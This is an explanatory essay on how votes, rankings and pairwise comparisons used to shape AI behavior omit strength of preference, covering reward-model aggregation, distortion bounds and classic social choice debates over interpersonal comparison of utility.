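# Strength of preference and comparison between people in public ratings of AI behavior

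## What votes and rankings record, and what they leave out

Developers of AI systems sometimes ask the public how those systems should behave. The questions tend to be ones that no technical test can settle, such as whether a chatbot should take sides in politics or how it should respond to a user who hints at suicide. Participants vote on proposed rules, choose the better of two responses, or rank several. The developer then combines thousands of these answers into a written rule, a score for each possible response, or data for training a model. Social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, has dealt with such problems since the 1950s.

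Votes and rankings record which option each person prefers. They leave out how much a person prefers one option to another, which is called *preference intensity* or strength of preference. Two consultations by leading AI companies relied on such data.

### The ballots in two consultations

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 American adults to help pick rules for a chatbot. Anthropic announced the exercise in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023). It used Polis, an open-source platform that shows participants short statements one at a time. Participants vote "Agree", "Disagree" or "Pass / Unsure" on each statement, and can write new ones for others to vote on. According to a later paper with the same title (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), 1,002 people contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. Moderation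 cut the statements to 275.

The team chose among these statements using a measure called group-aware consensus. Polis sorts participants into opinion groups by how similarly they vote, and in this case it found two groups. For each statement, the team estimated the probability that a random member of each group would agree, then multiplied the two probabilities. A statement with 90% agreement in one group and 80% in the other scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, just below the effective cutoff of 0.723. The team reworded the statements that passed as principles and trained a language model to follow them.

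Nothing in the published accounts suggests that participants could mark a statement as especially important. The ballot that Huang and colleagues describe has only the three responses. The change they report making to the standard interface was to require people to cast 30 votes, or vote on everything available, before adding their own statements. *Export*, a documentation page from the Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind Polis, lists four columns for each vote: the voter, the statement, the time and the vote.

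The word "importance" in Polis data could mislead readers, because it refers to values that the software computes rather than ratings that participants enter. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026), a study of 119 Polis conversations, lists a file of "participant importance" among the software's derived outputs. It also gives the formula Polis uses to decide which statement to show next. Polis computes one term in that formula, also named importance, from a statement's shares of agreement and passes and from how strongly the statement separates the opinion groups.

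Votes on the three-button ballot are coded as 1, 0 and −1, which the Computational Democracy Project's *Votes* describes as intentional and suited to the platform's algorithms. The same organization's *FAQ* attributes high participation to the simple interface, with roughly ten voters for every person who writes a statement. However, this coding records every agreement as equally strong. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not weight statements differently, although some principles probably matter more to people than others.

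OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a study in which about 1,000 people living in 19 countries each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where the ideal response is open to dispute. For each prompt, they ranked four candidate responses and explained their choices. OpenAI compared the rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and used the disagreements to propose changes to it. Participants also rated the importance of written criteria for a good response, but their rankings show only the order in which they placed the responses.

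### Ordinal data, cardinal data and utility

Votes, rankings and pairwise choices are *ordinal data*, which record only the order of options. In *cardinal data*, such as temperatures or sums of money, the size of the differences also has meaning. The codes 1, 0 and −1 in a Polis file only label three buttons. Pressing "Agree" records a 1 whether the participant agrees weakly or strongly.

*Utility* is a number that represents how good an option is for a person, or how much the person wants it. Suppose that one participant in a ranking study has utilities of 0.90, 0.88, 0.85 and 0.10 for four responses, and another has 0.90, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10. Both submit the same ranking, but the first would be content with any response except the last, while the second wants the top one and thinks little of the others. If a developer had to replace the top response with the runner-up, the first person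 would be barely disappointed and the second badly disappointed, but the developer couldn't tell this from their rankings.

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) lists other formats a developer could use, including numerical ratings and free comments. The paper proposes that feedback should be natural to give, informative about people's values and usable for training. Votes and rankings are fairly natural to give and usable for training, but they show only which options people prefer, not how strongly.

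### A rule that passes and lowers average utility

In a hypothetical vote, one hundred people decide on a rule that would make a chatbot decline medical questions and refer users to a doctor. Sixty of them can see a doctor easily and like the caution, and each would gain 0.2 in utility from the rule. The other forty have no doctor within reach, and each would lose 0.6. If everyone votes for the outcome that is better for them, the rule passes 60 to 40.

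By contrast, the rule lowers *average utility*, the mean over all participants. The sixty supporters gain 60 × 0.2 = 12 in total and the forty opponents lose 40 × 0.6 = 24, for a net change of −12, or −0.12 per person. This sum makes sense only if 0.2 and 0.6 share a unit, which is open to doubt. If each supporter gains 0.2, the rule lowers the average whenever each opponent loses more than 0.3.

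If the stakes were swapped, so that each of the sixty gained 0.6 and each of the forty lost 0.2, the rule would raise average utility by 0.28. Nobody's vote would change, so the result would still be 60 to 40. A developer who sees only the votes cannot tell the harmful rule from the beneficial one.

A counting rule that better protects smaller groups has the same problem. If the sixty and the forty are the two opinion groups in a Polis conversation, agreement among the forty is close to zero, so group-aware consensus is also close to zero and the statement fails. That is the better outcome in the original case. But the statement also fails when the stakes are swapped, and people then miss out on the gain of 0.28. Group-aware consensus guards against a majority overriding a smaller group by counting votes within each group, so it measures how widely a group objects but not how much the objectors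 stand to lose.

### How choices become scores

Developers use much of the human feedback that shapes AI systems without turning it into written rules. In the usual procedure, as Conitzer and colleagues describe it, people compare two responses to the same prompt and choose one. The developer uses many such choices to train a *reward model*, which scores responses, and then trains the AI to produce responses that score highly.

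The bridge between choices and scores is often the *Bradley-Terry model*, a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It turns the difference between two options' scores into the probability that one is chosen over the other:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of A and B, and $e$ is about 2.718. If A has a score of 2 and B a score of 1, A wins about 73% of the time. A difference of 2 gives about 88%, and equal scores give 50%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 11 and 10 also give about 73%.

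In training, the developer uses the formula to find the scores that best fit the observed choices. If 73 of 100 choices favor A, the fitted difference in scores is about 1. Each input records only a choice, so the size of the difference comes from how often people chose A. The scores still look cardinal, since one gap can be twice another.

When the choices come from many people, that frequency largely reflects how many of them prefer each response. If sixty of the hundred people in the medical example choose a response that follows the rule and forty choose one that does not, the formula puts the first ahead by the natural logarithm of 60/40, about 0.41. If the stakes are swapped, the lead is still 0.41. Conitzer and colleagues attribute this problem to the method's assumption that a single true reward function underlies everyone's choices and that departures from it are noise. Under that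 assumption, the forty have the same preference as the sixty and chose the other response by mistake.

This holds as long as people reliably choose what is better for them. If they choose erratically, the count can partly reflect how strong their preferences are. Suppose each person follows the Bradley-Terry formula, with their own gain or loss as the score difference. The sixty, who have little at stake, then pick the rule-following response only 55% of the time. The forty pick it by mistake 35% of the time, so it gets about 47 choices out of 100 and loses. How much the count reflects strength depends on how error-prone people are and on whether their errors follow the formula, and a tally of single choices shows neither.

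### Two separate losses

Ordinal data lose information in two places, and a remedy for one need not repair the other.

First, votes don't record how one person weighs different questions against each other. The constitution from the 2023 exercise includes principles favoring the response that "is most friendly" and the one that least endorses torture, slavery or cruelty. If a participant agreed with both statements, their votes don't show which mattered more to them. This matters in practice when principles conflict. The same constitution favors responses that are as helpful as possible and responses that least invade privacy, and these principles conflict when a user asks for a former partner's home address. Huang and colleagues left such trade-offs to the model. OpenAI notes a similar limit in its own study, where participants judged differences in behavior in isolation, without weighing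 one principle against another.

Second, votes and rankings leave out how different people's stakes compare, even when there is only one question. In the medical rule example, the votes don't record that each opponent stands to lose three times what each supporter stands to gain. To supply that information, someone has to make an *interpersonal comparison*, a judgment that one person's gain or loss is larger than, equal to or smaller than another's.

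If a participant ranked the Polis statements she had voted on by importance, the ranking would show which ones matter more to her. But her top statement might matter less to her than the tenth on someone else's list matters to him, and no amount of detail about her own priorities would reveal that.

### What strength of preference is not

People mistake confidence, which is how sure someone is of a judgment, for strength of preference. A participant can be certain that one of two jokes is funnier and not mind which one the chatbot tells. The same participant can be torn over whether a chatbot should alert anyone when a user hints at suicide, yet believe that the wrong policy would be terrible. The Polis ballot blurs this distinction in its "Pass / Unsure" option, which Huang and colleagues read as "neutrality or indecision". Someone who passes may not care, or may care but be unable to decide.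 The Stanford textbook chapter *Aggregation* suggests asking annotators separately how confident they are in their labels. That would help a developer discount careless or tired answers, but it would not measure how much annotators care.

The size of a quality gap is a different matter. It is a judgment about the responses by some standard, such as accuracy, and people with nothing at stake can make it. A rater may find one answer about Portuguese tax law far more accurate than another without ever planning to pay tax in Portugal. Conversely, two answers may be equally accurate and clear, but one may contain a phrase that a particular reader finds deeply insulting. Developers often ask raters which response better meets a criterion such as helpfulness, and Conitzer and colleagues ask how such judgments relate to the raters' own preferences.

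The number of people who agree with a statement doesn't show how strongly they feel about it, though it is easy to read it that way, especially when a consultation reports agreement as a score. Anthropic says that participants submitted many near-identical statements and that its team merged them, while acknowledging that keeping the duplicates might have better preserved majority opinion. Repetition of an idea is some evidence of how many people hold it, but weak evidence of how much it matters to any of them. The friendliness principle entered the constitution because people broadly agreed with it, while a statement that the AI should put the common good above individual rights was left out because the two opinion groups disagreed about it. We can't tell from the 38,252 votes whether people cared far more about the second question than the first, or hardly cared about either.

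## When the missing information changes the result

A vote that leaves out strength of preference often gives the right answer on average utility anyway. Whether it does depends on how much the losing side loses for each unit that the winning side gains. Suppose a share $p$ of people support a rule and gain $g$ each on average, while everyone else loses $l$ each on average. The rule raises average utility exactly when

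$$\frac{l}{g} < \frac{p}{1-p}$$

With 60% support, the break-even ratio is 1.5, well below the medical rule's ratio of 3. It rises to 3 at 75% support, 9 at 90% and 99 at 99%.

A designer who has only the votes doesn't know $l/g$, but can work out how large it would have to be to change the result and judge whether that is believable. It is hard to believe that people who want emoji in a chatbot's answers care nine times as much as people who don't. But a ratio of 99 is believable for a rule on how a chatbot responds to someone in a suicidal crisis, because the rule could matter enormously to a few users and hardly at all to the rest.

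This test covers a yes-or-no question that people answer reliably. Much of the data used to build AI systems comes from people who choose among more than two options and sometimes pick one they like less. With such data, the result also depends on how the developer turns choices into scores.

### What a reward model ranks by

A single reward model fitted to comparisons pooled from many people ranks options by *Borda score*, the share of comparisons that an option wins against the other options. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove this in *Distributional Preference Learning* for cases where the model's input is missing something that affects people's choices, such as who is choosing. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, randomly drawn pairs and a model that can give each option any score.

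The mathematics is old. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace it back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo and give a short proof. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula means adjusting the scores until each option's predicted share of wins equals its actual share:

$$\text{Borda}(y) = \text{average over opponents } z \text{ of } \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_y-r_z)}}$$

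The right-hand side grows as $r_y$ grows, so an option with a larger share of wins must have a higher score.

If people always choose the option they prefer, an option's Borda score is also its average percentile, meaning the percentage of options that each person likes less than this one, averaged over everyone. A person's favorite counts the same whether they like it much more than the runner-up or only slightly more, so the score leaves out strength of preference, which is needed to calculate average utility.

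Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the harm with a hypothetical chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, which slightly improves the answers for most users but badly hurts the students who need the money.

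In that case the majority preference conflicts with the average utility. With three or more options, a reward model can go wrong even when the two agree. Suppose 51 people have utilities of 1, 0.2 and 0.1 for responses A, B and C, and 49 people have 0, 0.3 and 0.2. A has the highest average utility, 0.51 against about 0.25 for B, and it beats each of the others by 51 to 49. But B wins 49% of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, so its Borda score, the average of those two win rates, is 74.5%, while A's is 51%. The reward model ranks B first because B always beats C, even though C is nobody's first choice.

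The designer's choice of which responses to compare can therefore determine which one training favors. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) shows this for direct preference optimization, a method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model but ranks responses in the same way. In one example, two equally large groups judge three responses with average utilities of 4.5, 5 and 4. The first two responses appear equally often. If the third makes up 2% of the responses people see, training favors the second, which has the highest average utility. If the third makes up 4%, training favors the first. The example assumes unlimited data, so collecting more would not change the result.

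The same researchers looked for the effect in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They treated the possible answers as competing options. "Not too likely" had the highest Borda score, although it was only the second or third choice of each political group, but "not at all likely" had the highest estimated average utility. This is weak evidence about strength of preference because the researchers inferred utilities for whole political groups, using an assumed formula that links utility to choice, rather than measuring respondents' utilities.

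### What inconsistent choices reveal

When people's mistakes follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the count contains some information about strength of preference, which is why the medical rule got only 47% of the choices earlier. The amount of information depends on the sharpness, a number $\beta$ that multiplies the utility difference in the formula. The 47% figure is for $\beta = 1$.

At a sharpness of 5, people pick the better option 73% of the time when the difference is 0.2 and 95% of the time when it is 0.6. In the medical example, the sixty supporters therefore choose the rule-following response 73% of the time, and the forty opponents choose it 5% of the time. It wins about 46% of all comparisons, so it loses overall, which is the correct result by average utility.

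At a sharpness of 25, the supporters choose the rule-following response more than 99% of the time and the opponents almost never do. The rule wins about 60% of comparisons, so the verdict wrongly favors it. The verdict changes from right to wrong at a sharpness of about 7.8. Below that, the supporters make enough mistakes to shrink their side's count, because they have little at stake. Above it, both sides choose so consistently that the count mostly reflects how many people are on each side.

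If we swap the stakes, so that supporters gain 0.6 and opponents lose 0.2, the rule wins 68% of comparisons at a sharpness of 5, compared with 46% for the original stakes. At a sharpness of 25, it wins 60.3% with the swapped stakes and 59.6% with the original ones, a difference that a sample of 1,000 people could not reliably detect. Designers usually want participants to answer carefully, but under this model perfectly careful answers contain no information about strength of preference.

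Mistakes help the count reflect strength of preference only if people make fewer of them when they care more. Suppose instead that everyone misreads the question 20% of the time, however much they have at stake. The rule then wins 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56% of comparisons, and it stays ahead at any error rate below half. A designer who finds that participants contradict themselves when they see a question twice still doesn't know whether their mistakes depend on how much they care.

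### The same comparisons from different populations

Even when people make the right sort of mistakes, a designer who saw only the 46% could not be sure whether the rule would raise average utility. If 20 people out of 100 each gain 1 from the rule and the other 80 each lose 0.147, the rule again wins about 46% of comparisons at a sharpness of 5, but this time it would raise average utility by about 0.08.

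Two populations can produce the same comparison data but have different average utilities, so comparisons don't identify average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when people choose without error, no method can always rank options by average utility, even with unlimited comparisons. Shirali and colleagues prove the same for any choice formula that varies smoothly with the utility difference, as long as the data don't show who made each choice.

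Halpern and colleagues point out one case where the count would determine the average exactly, which is if the probability of choosing an option rose in a straight line with the utility difference. For instance, if each person chose the rule with a probability of one half plus half their gain, an average gain of −0.12 would mean the rule won 44% of comparisons. The Bradley-Terry curve is almost straight for small differences but flattens out for large ones, so it understates large stakes.

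### How much average utility a method can lose

Comparisons don't identify average utility, so a method that relies on them can choose the wrong option. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how bad this mistake can be with *distortion*, the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility that a method achieves. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2.5 means that in the worst case a method delivers 40% of the best achievable average utility.

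In their model, each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every option and chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula with sharpness $\beta$. The number of comparisons is unlimited, but each person may supply as few as one. They prove that with one comparison per person and many options, no method can guarantee a distortion lower than

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

At a sharpness of 5 this is about 2.5. For large values of $\beta$ it is close to $\beta/2$.

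The proof constructs a population in which the comparisons don't show which option has the highest average utility. At a sharpness of 5, 11.2% of people have a utility of 1 for a special option and 0 for all the others. Everyone else has a utility of 0 for the special option and 0.05 for each of the others. The minority almost always chooses the special option, and the majority chooses it 44% of the time because its preference is weak. Overall, every option wins 50% of its comparisons with every other. The special option has an average utility of 0.112 and the others have 0.044, a ratio of about 2.5, but the data would look the same whichever option was special. A method that relies on these comparisons can do no better than picking at random, and with many options it will almost certainly pick the wrong one.

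The bound compares two slopes of the Bradley-Terry curve, which relates the utility difference between two options to the probability of choosing one over the other. At a sharpness of 5, the slope near zero is 2.5 times the average slope from zero to the largest possible difference. The count can therefore undervalue a few people with large stakes by up to that factor, relative to many people with small ones.

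Asking each person for two comparisons could reveal which option is the special one. If each person's choices are independent given their utilities, the special option would win both of one person's comparisons about 28% of the time, against 25% for any other option, because the same few people choose it every time. However, Gölz and colleagues show that the bound still applies to any method that almost never picks an option that loses to every other option by majority. They change the population slightly so that the special option narrowly loses every contest. Such a method then almost never picks the special option, even though it is the best one.

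Standard reward-model training does worse than the bound. If nothing limits how far training can change the AI, it ends up producing the option with the highest Borda score. Its distortion is then at least roughly $\beta$ for large $\beta$ and at most the square of the expression above. At three levels of sharpness, the bounds work out as follows:

| Sharpness | Share of comparisons the medical rule wins | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Distortion of reward-model training |
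|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 1.08 | 1.12 to 1.17 |
| 5 | 46% | 2.53 | 3.5 to 6.4 |
| 25 | 60% | 12.5 | 22.6 to 156 |

Gölz and colleagues note that the same bounds apply to Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks AI models by fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to users' choices. Its top model could serve users much worse on average than a lower-ranked one.

In practice, developers also limit how far training can move a model from its starting point. They measure the change with KL divergence, which compares the probabilities the old and new versions give each response. With such a limit, the distortion of reward-model training can grow exponentially with sharpness.

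For example, suppose that at a sharpness of 5, 97% of people have utilities of 0.2, 0 and 1 for responses A, B and C, while 3% have 0, 1 and 0. Nearly all comparisons include C. B beats C 3.6% of the time and A beats it 3.2% of the time, so B gets the higher score. If the starting model almost never produces C, training can do little under the limit except shift the model between A and B. It shifts the model toward B, even though B's average utility is 0.03 and A's is 0.19. Gölz and colleagues also show that if the developer doesn't draw the two responses in each pair independently, the distortion has no upper bound.

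An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback avoids this problem. It looks for a mix of responses that people prefer at least half the time to the output of any other model within the same limit, without scoring the responses. Those other models include the one with the highest average utility, so the average utility of the mix can't be too far behind. Nash learning's distortion equals the lower bound, whatever the limit and however the developer samples the pairs. But it still uses only people's choices, and in the medical example at a sharpness of 25, it picks the harmful rule, as a majority vote does.

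How worrying these figures are depends on the sharpness, which nobody knows for a typical consultation. Gölz and colleagues suggest gauging it by how often people would pick an option they value at 0 over one they value at 1. If people do so 1% of the time, the sharpness is about 4.6 and Nash learning has a distortion of 2.34, which they consider reasonable for a worst case. If people do so once in 10,000 times, the distortion bound rises to about 4.6. For people who never make mistakes, earlier work found that the Borda rule's distortion is infinite.

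The ratio also depends on where zero lies on the utility scale. If each person's worse outcome counts as 0 in the medical example, the average is 0.12 with the rule and 0.24 without it, a ratio of 2. Adding 0.3 to every utility lowers the ratio to about 1.3, though the rule still lowers the average by 0.12. Distortion is a good way to compare methods, but it doesn't predict the loss in a particular consultation.

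### What ordinal data can recover

The case for ordinal data starts with majority preferences. Response A above won every majority contest but still lost under reward-model training, which seems to count against the training even for someone who doesn't care about average utility. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, prove that this can't happen when only one person judges each pair of responses. Every pair then has a clear winner, so a response's Borda score is the share of opponents it beats, and a response that beats all the others ranks first. The researchers consider one judge per pair normal practice because a second would double the cost.

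If several people judge each pair, developers can restore the guarantee by training only on the majority's choice. This ranks responses by how many other responses they beat by majority vote, a method social choice theorists call the Copeland rule.

The first result shows only that the reward model reproduces the winner in the labels. With one judge per pair, the "majority" is a single person, so the result doesn't show that most of the public would choose that winner. Training on majority choices preserves the public's majorities if enough people judge each pair. But it treats a 51 to 49 split the same as a 99 to 1 split, which discards the only information the counts held about strength of preference.

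In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) recover average utility itself from one comparison per person by assuming more about what people want. In their model, each response has numerical features, and each person has a weight for each feature. A person's utility for a response is the sum of its features, each multiplied by that person's weight for it.

In each comparison, a person then says yes or no to a direction in the space of features, such as "more cautious and slightly less friendly". If the questions cover all directions evenly, the average of the directions that one person says yes to points along that person's weights. The researchers can't compute this average for anyone who answers only one question, but they can average everyone's answers to get the average weights, and use those to calculate the average utility of any response. The number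 of people they need grows in proportion to the number of features, and the method still works if people choose by the Bradley-Terry formula.

This doesn't contradict the lower bound, which allows any pattern of utilities across options. The difference arises because people show how much they care about one thing by what they give up for it. In the medical example, people might have to weigh the rule against the friendliness of the answer. Supporters who care little about the rule would give it up for a friendlier answer, while opponents would accept a less friendly answer to avoid the rule.

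The model also requires every person's weights to have the same length. If a supporter has a weight of 0.2 on the rule, their other weights must have a combined length of about 0.98. For an opponent with a weight of −0.6, it must be 0.8. Someone who cares twice as much as another person about everything makes the same choices and counts the same. So people's choices show how each side trades the rule against other things, but the comparison between people depends on the assumption that everyone's weights have the same length.

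One comparison per person still can't reveal how much people disagree. If half the population has exactly the opposite weights to the other half, every question splits 50 to 50, whatever the two halves disagree about. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person identify the full distribution of weights. A single question that asks whether the preference is stronger than some threshold also identifies it, for almost any threshold. A designer could then look for a response that leaves fewer people badly off. Estimating the spread of the weights from two comparisons takes a manageable number of samples, but the number needed for finer details of the distribution grows very fast with the number of features.

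Shirali and colleagues get a smaller benefit from two comparisons per person without assuming that utilities are linear. Standard training treats the population as if everyone had the average utility difference. In the medical example at a sharpness of 5, such a population would choose the rule 35% of the time, but the real one chooses it 46% of the time because people disagree. Pairs of choices by the same person can be used to estimate how much people's utility differences vary, and correcting for this raises the prediction from 35% to 48%. The correction is only approximate, and it can't be made with anonymous data.

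In principle, complete feedback from every type of user would allow exact learning. But Shirali and colleagues prove that any direct training method that reliably reaches the right answer must ignore every comparison on which the types disagree. The alternative is to train a separate reward model for each type, which takes more computation to train and more space to store.

Halpern and colleagues review other ways to learn more from each person, including asking for the best of three responses and recording how long people take to choose. The easiest step is to record who made each choice. Polis includes this information in its exported data, but comparison datasets for training AI often leave it out.

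### When a designer can leave strength out

If everyone prefers the same option, it has the highest average utility however one person's gain compares with another's. If a minority disagrees, the break-even ratio shows how extreme their stakes would have to be to change the result. The designer should still count the votes directly instead of relying on a reward model's scores. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model restricted to a weighted sum of features can score a response lower than another even when everyone prefers it.

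A designer can also skip measuring strength of preference when people disagree in the same way about every option. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under a mild technical condition, a reward model ranks options by average utility if people's utilities vary around each option's average independently and in the same way. This assumption might hold roughly for several wordings of the same advice, where people's tastes differ but no wording matters especially to one group. It fails for the Pell Grant and the medical rule, where one option has large stakes for an identifiable minority. A designer can often identify such a group before anyone votes.

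Siththaranjan and colleagues also offer a way to find conflicting judgments in existing data. Their method estimates a range of scores for each response, which is wide where people's judgments conflict. They tested it on a dataset that mixes judgments of helpfulness with judgments of harmlessness. In one version of the method, differences between responses explained 53% of the variation in scores for the mixed data, compared with 89% and 77% for the two halves separately. A low figure indicates that the data combine conflicting standards or preferences, but it can't show which side cares more because it comes from the same comparisons.

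A few comparisons per person may be enough if the questions cover many trade-offs and the designer is willing to assume that everyone cares equally overall. The designer then has to defend that assumption and the assumption that utilities are linear in the features.

Finally, a designer may not be aiming for the highest average utility. One who wants each person to have an equal vote, or wants a rule that both opinion groups accept, needs only the votes. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. A designer who chooses majority rule for that reason can leave out strength of preference, even when measuring it would reverse the result. They should then report that the result has majority support, not that it is best for people on average.

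## Whether one person's strength of preference can be compared with another's

The verdict against the medical rule holds only if the supporters' gain of 0.2 and the opponents' loss of 0.6 are measured in the same unit. We can't establish a common unit from a record of what each person would choose. Economists and philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century over whether we can establish one in some other way.

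### The missing unit

The standard way to measure one person's strength of preference uses gambles. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot a medical question, and she prefers a direct answer to a cautious one and a cautious one to a refusal. If she is indifferent between a guaranteed cautious answer and a gamble with an 80% chance of a direct answer and a 20% chance of a refusal, the cautious answer lies 80% of the way from her worst option to her best. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices among gambles meet a few consistency conditions has a utility function of this kind. The function is cardinal, meaning that it gives the relative sizes of the steps between options as well as their order. Her step from a refusal to a cautious answer is four times her step from a cautious answer to a direct one.

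The method never fixes the size of her unit, though. If a function $u$ predicts all her choices, then so does

$$u^* = a + b\,u \quad \text{for any } a \text{ and any } b > 0$$

The constant $a$ drops out when we compare two options. The multiplier $b$ makes no difference as long as we look at one person, but it matters once we add people together. If $b_S$ is the multiplier for the supporters of the medical rule and $b_O$ the one for its opponents, the rule changes total utility by

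$$60 \times 0.2\,b_S - 40 \times 0.6\,b_O = 12\,b_S - 24\,b_O$$

With both multipliers at 1, the average change is −0.12. If we raise the supporters' multiplier to 3, the average becomes +0.12, although nobody would choose differently in any vote or gamble. The average becomes positive once the supporters' multiplier exceeds twice the opponents'.

Asking people for scores instead of choices doesn't make their strength of preference comparable. In *A Roadmap for End-to-End Robust Alignment*, a research plan for making AI systems act on people's preferences, Hoang (2020) points out that one person's score of 5 may not mean the same as another's.

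How consistently people choose doesn't by itself show who cares more, because under the Bradley-Terry formula consistency depends on both utilities and sharpness. A supporter who cared three times as much would choose more consistently if their sharpness stayed the same, but would make the same mistakes as before if it fell to a third. The earlier calculations got a common unit by assuming that everyone has the same sharpness.

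### Robbins and the limits of evidence

The economist Lionel Robbins is the best-known skeptic. In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932), he criticized a popular argument for redistribution, that moving money from rich to poor raises total satisfaction because an extra pound is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one. He objected to treating a comparison between two minds as if it were a finding about a single mind.

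Two observers who disagree about whether A prefers one good to another can ask A or watch what A buys. Neither test would settle whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than B gets from £2,000. A and B may each claim to be more satisfied, and a blood test wouldn't measure satisfaction. Robbins imagined someone who insisted that members of his caste could get ten times as much satisfaction from an income as members of a lower caste. We might find this hateful, but we couldn't show that it was false, nor could we show that people have equal capacities for satisfaction. He concluded that equal capacity is a convention, which people can defend on ethical or practical grounds but not scientific ones.

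If two opinion groups in a consultation each report that a question matters far more to them than to the other side, asking them again won't settle who is right.

Robbins wanted economists to keep treating people as equal when comparing their utilities, and to admit that this assumption came from outside their science. Many readers have instead taken him to mean that nobody should make such comparisons. Mises Wire's *The Problem of Measuring the Utility Gained from Taxes* corrects this reading with quotations from his 1938 comment, *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (reprinted in 1997). He called himself a provisional utilitarian there and said that political calculations that don't treat people as equal are, in most cases, "morally revolting". He opened the comment by calling the practical implications of his dispute with the economist Roy Harrod "very slender". His argument therefore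 gives a developer no reason to prefer a vote count to a sum of utilities, but it does mean that a developer who publishes a sum should also publish the assumption about units behind it.

### Arrow's theorem and what comparisons make possible

Kenneth Arrow went further in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), the book that founded modern social choice theory. He held that interpersonal comparisons have no meaning and left them out of his framework. A good argument for leaving them out is that if two populations would behave identically in every situation, a developer has no evidence for treating them differently, so a decision rule should give both the same result.

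Arrow proved that no rule based on ordinal data can turn every set of individual preferences into a consistent collective ranking of three or more options while meeting three conditions. The rule must rank one option above another if everyone prefers it. Its ranking of two options must depend only on people's preferences between those two, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. And no single person may decide every result.

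It is tempting to blame the missing strength of preference, but measuring it separately for each person doesn't help. The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that the impossibility remains even if we know everyone's cardinal utilities, as long as we can't compare them. The philosopher Christian List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, sets out which kinds of comparison remove it:

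| What the data contain | Comparison between people that has meaning | Can a rule meet Arrow's conditions? |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's order of options | None | No |
| Each person's order and relative gaps | None | No |
| Order, with levels on a shared scale | Who is better off | Yes |
| Relative gaps, in a shared unit | Whose gain is larger | Yes |
| Order, with a shared zero | Who is above or below zero | Yes |

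A shared zero is a line between good and bad that means the same for everyone. A rule that ranks options by how many people each leaves above the line, and breaks ties by one fixed person's ranking, meets all of Arrow's conditions. Nobody would recommend that tie-break, but the rule shows how little information is needed to meet the conditions. An "Agree" vote on Polis is like saying that a statement is above the participant's own line, and counting these votes treats everyone's line as the same.

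Comparing levels and comparing gains can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose the sixty supporters of the medical rule see doctors often because they are chronically ill, and the rule raises their utility from 0.1 to 0.3. The forty opponents are healthy, and the rule lowers their utility from 0.95 to 0.35. A developer who can compare gains rejects the rule because total utility falls by 12, as before. A developer who can compare only levels might judge the rule by how the worst-off people fare, and would then accept it because it raises the lowest utility from 0.1 to 0.3.

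Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers showed in 1977 how closely these two decisions follow from what can be compared. They required a rule to treat everyone alike and to favor any change that helps someone and harms nobody, and they kept Arrow's conditions of independence and of a ranking in every possible case. If gains are comparable but levels aren't, the only rule that meets these requirements is to add up utilities. If levels are comparable but gains aren't, the rule must put the worst-off first, provided that unaffected people don't influence the result and that the rule gives equality some minimal weight. So a developer who reports average utility has already decided that gains are what can be compared, or at least what should matter.

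### Partial comparisons

Sen also thought that utility could be partially comparable between people. He asked whether Nero's gain from the burning of Rome could have outweighed the losses of all the other Romans. Most people can answer without knowing the exact exchange rate between Nero's utility and theirs. Sen proposed allowing a range of exchange rates and accepting only the verdicts that hold throughout the range.

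The medical rule is harmful on average unless a supporter's unit is worth at least twice an opponent's. A developer who thinks the units could differ by at most a factor of 1.5 in either direction can therefore call the rule harmful on average, but one who thinks they could differ by a factor of 3 can't tell. Using a range answers Arrow's objection better than Robbins's, because someone still has to choose the range. But people who could never agree on an exact ratio may well agree that it is less than 2.

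### Imagining other people's lives

John Harsanyi, an economist who defended utilitarianism, thought people could compare strengths of preference by imagining themselves in each other's place. An observer imagines having an equal chance of being anyone in the population, with that person's circumstances and tastes, and asks which policy would be the better gamble. In the medical case, the observer imagines a 60% chance of being a supporter and a 40% chance of being an opponent. Weighing these two lives still requires an interpersonal comparison, but the observer makes it through a familiar kind of decision, a choice under risk.

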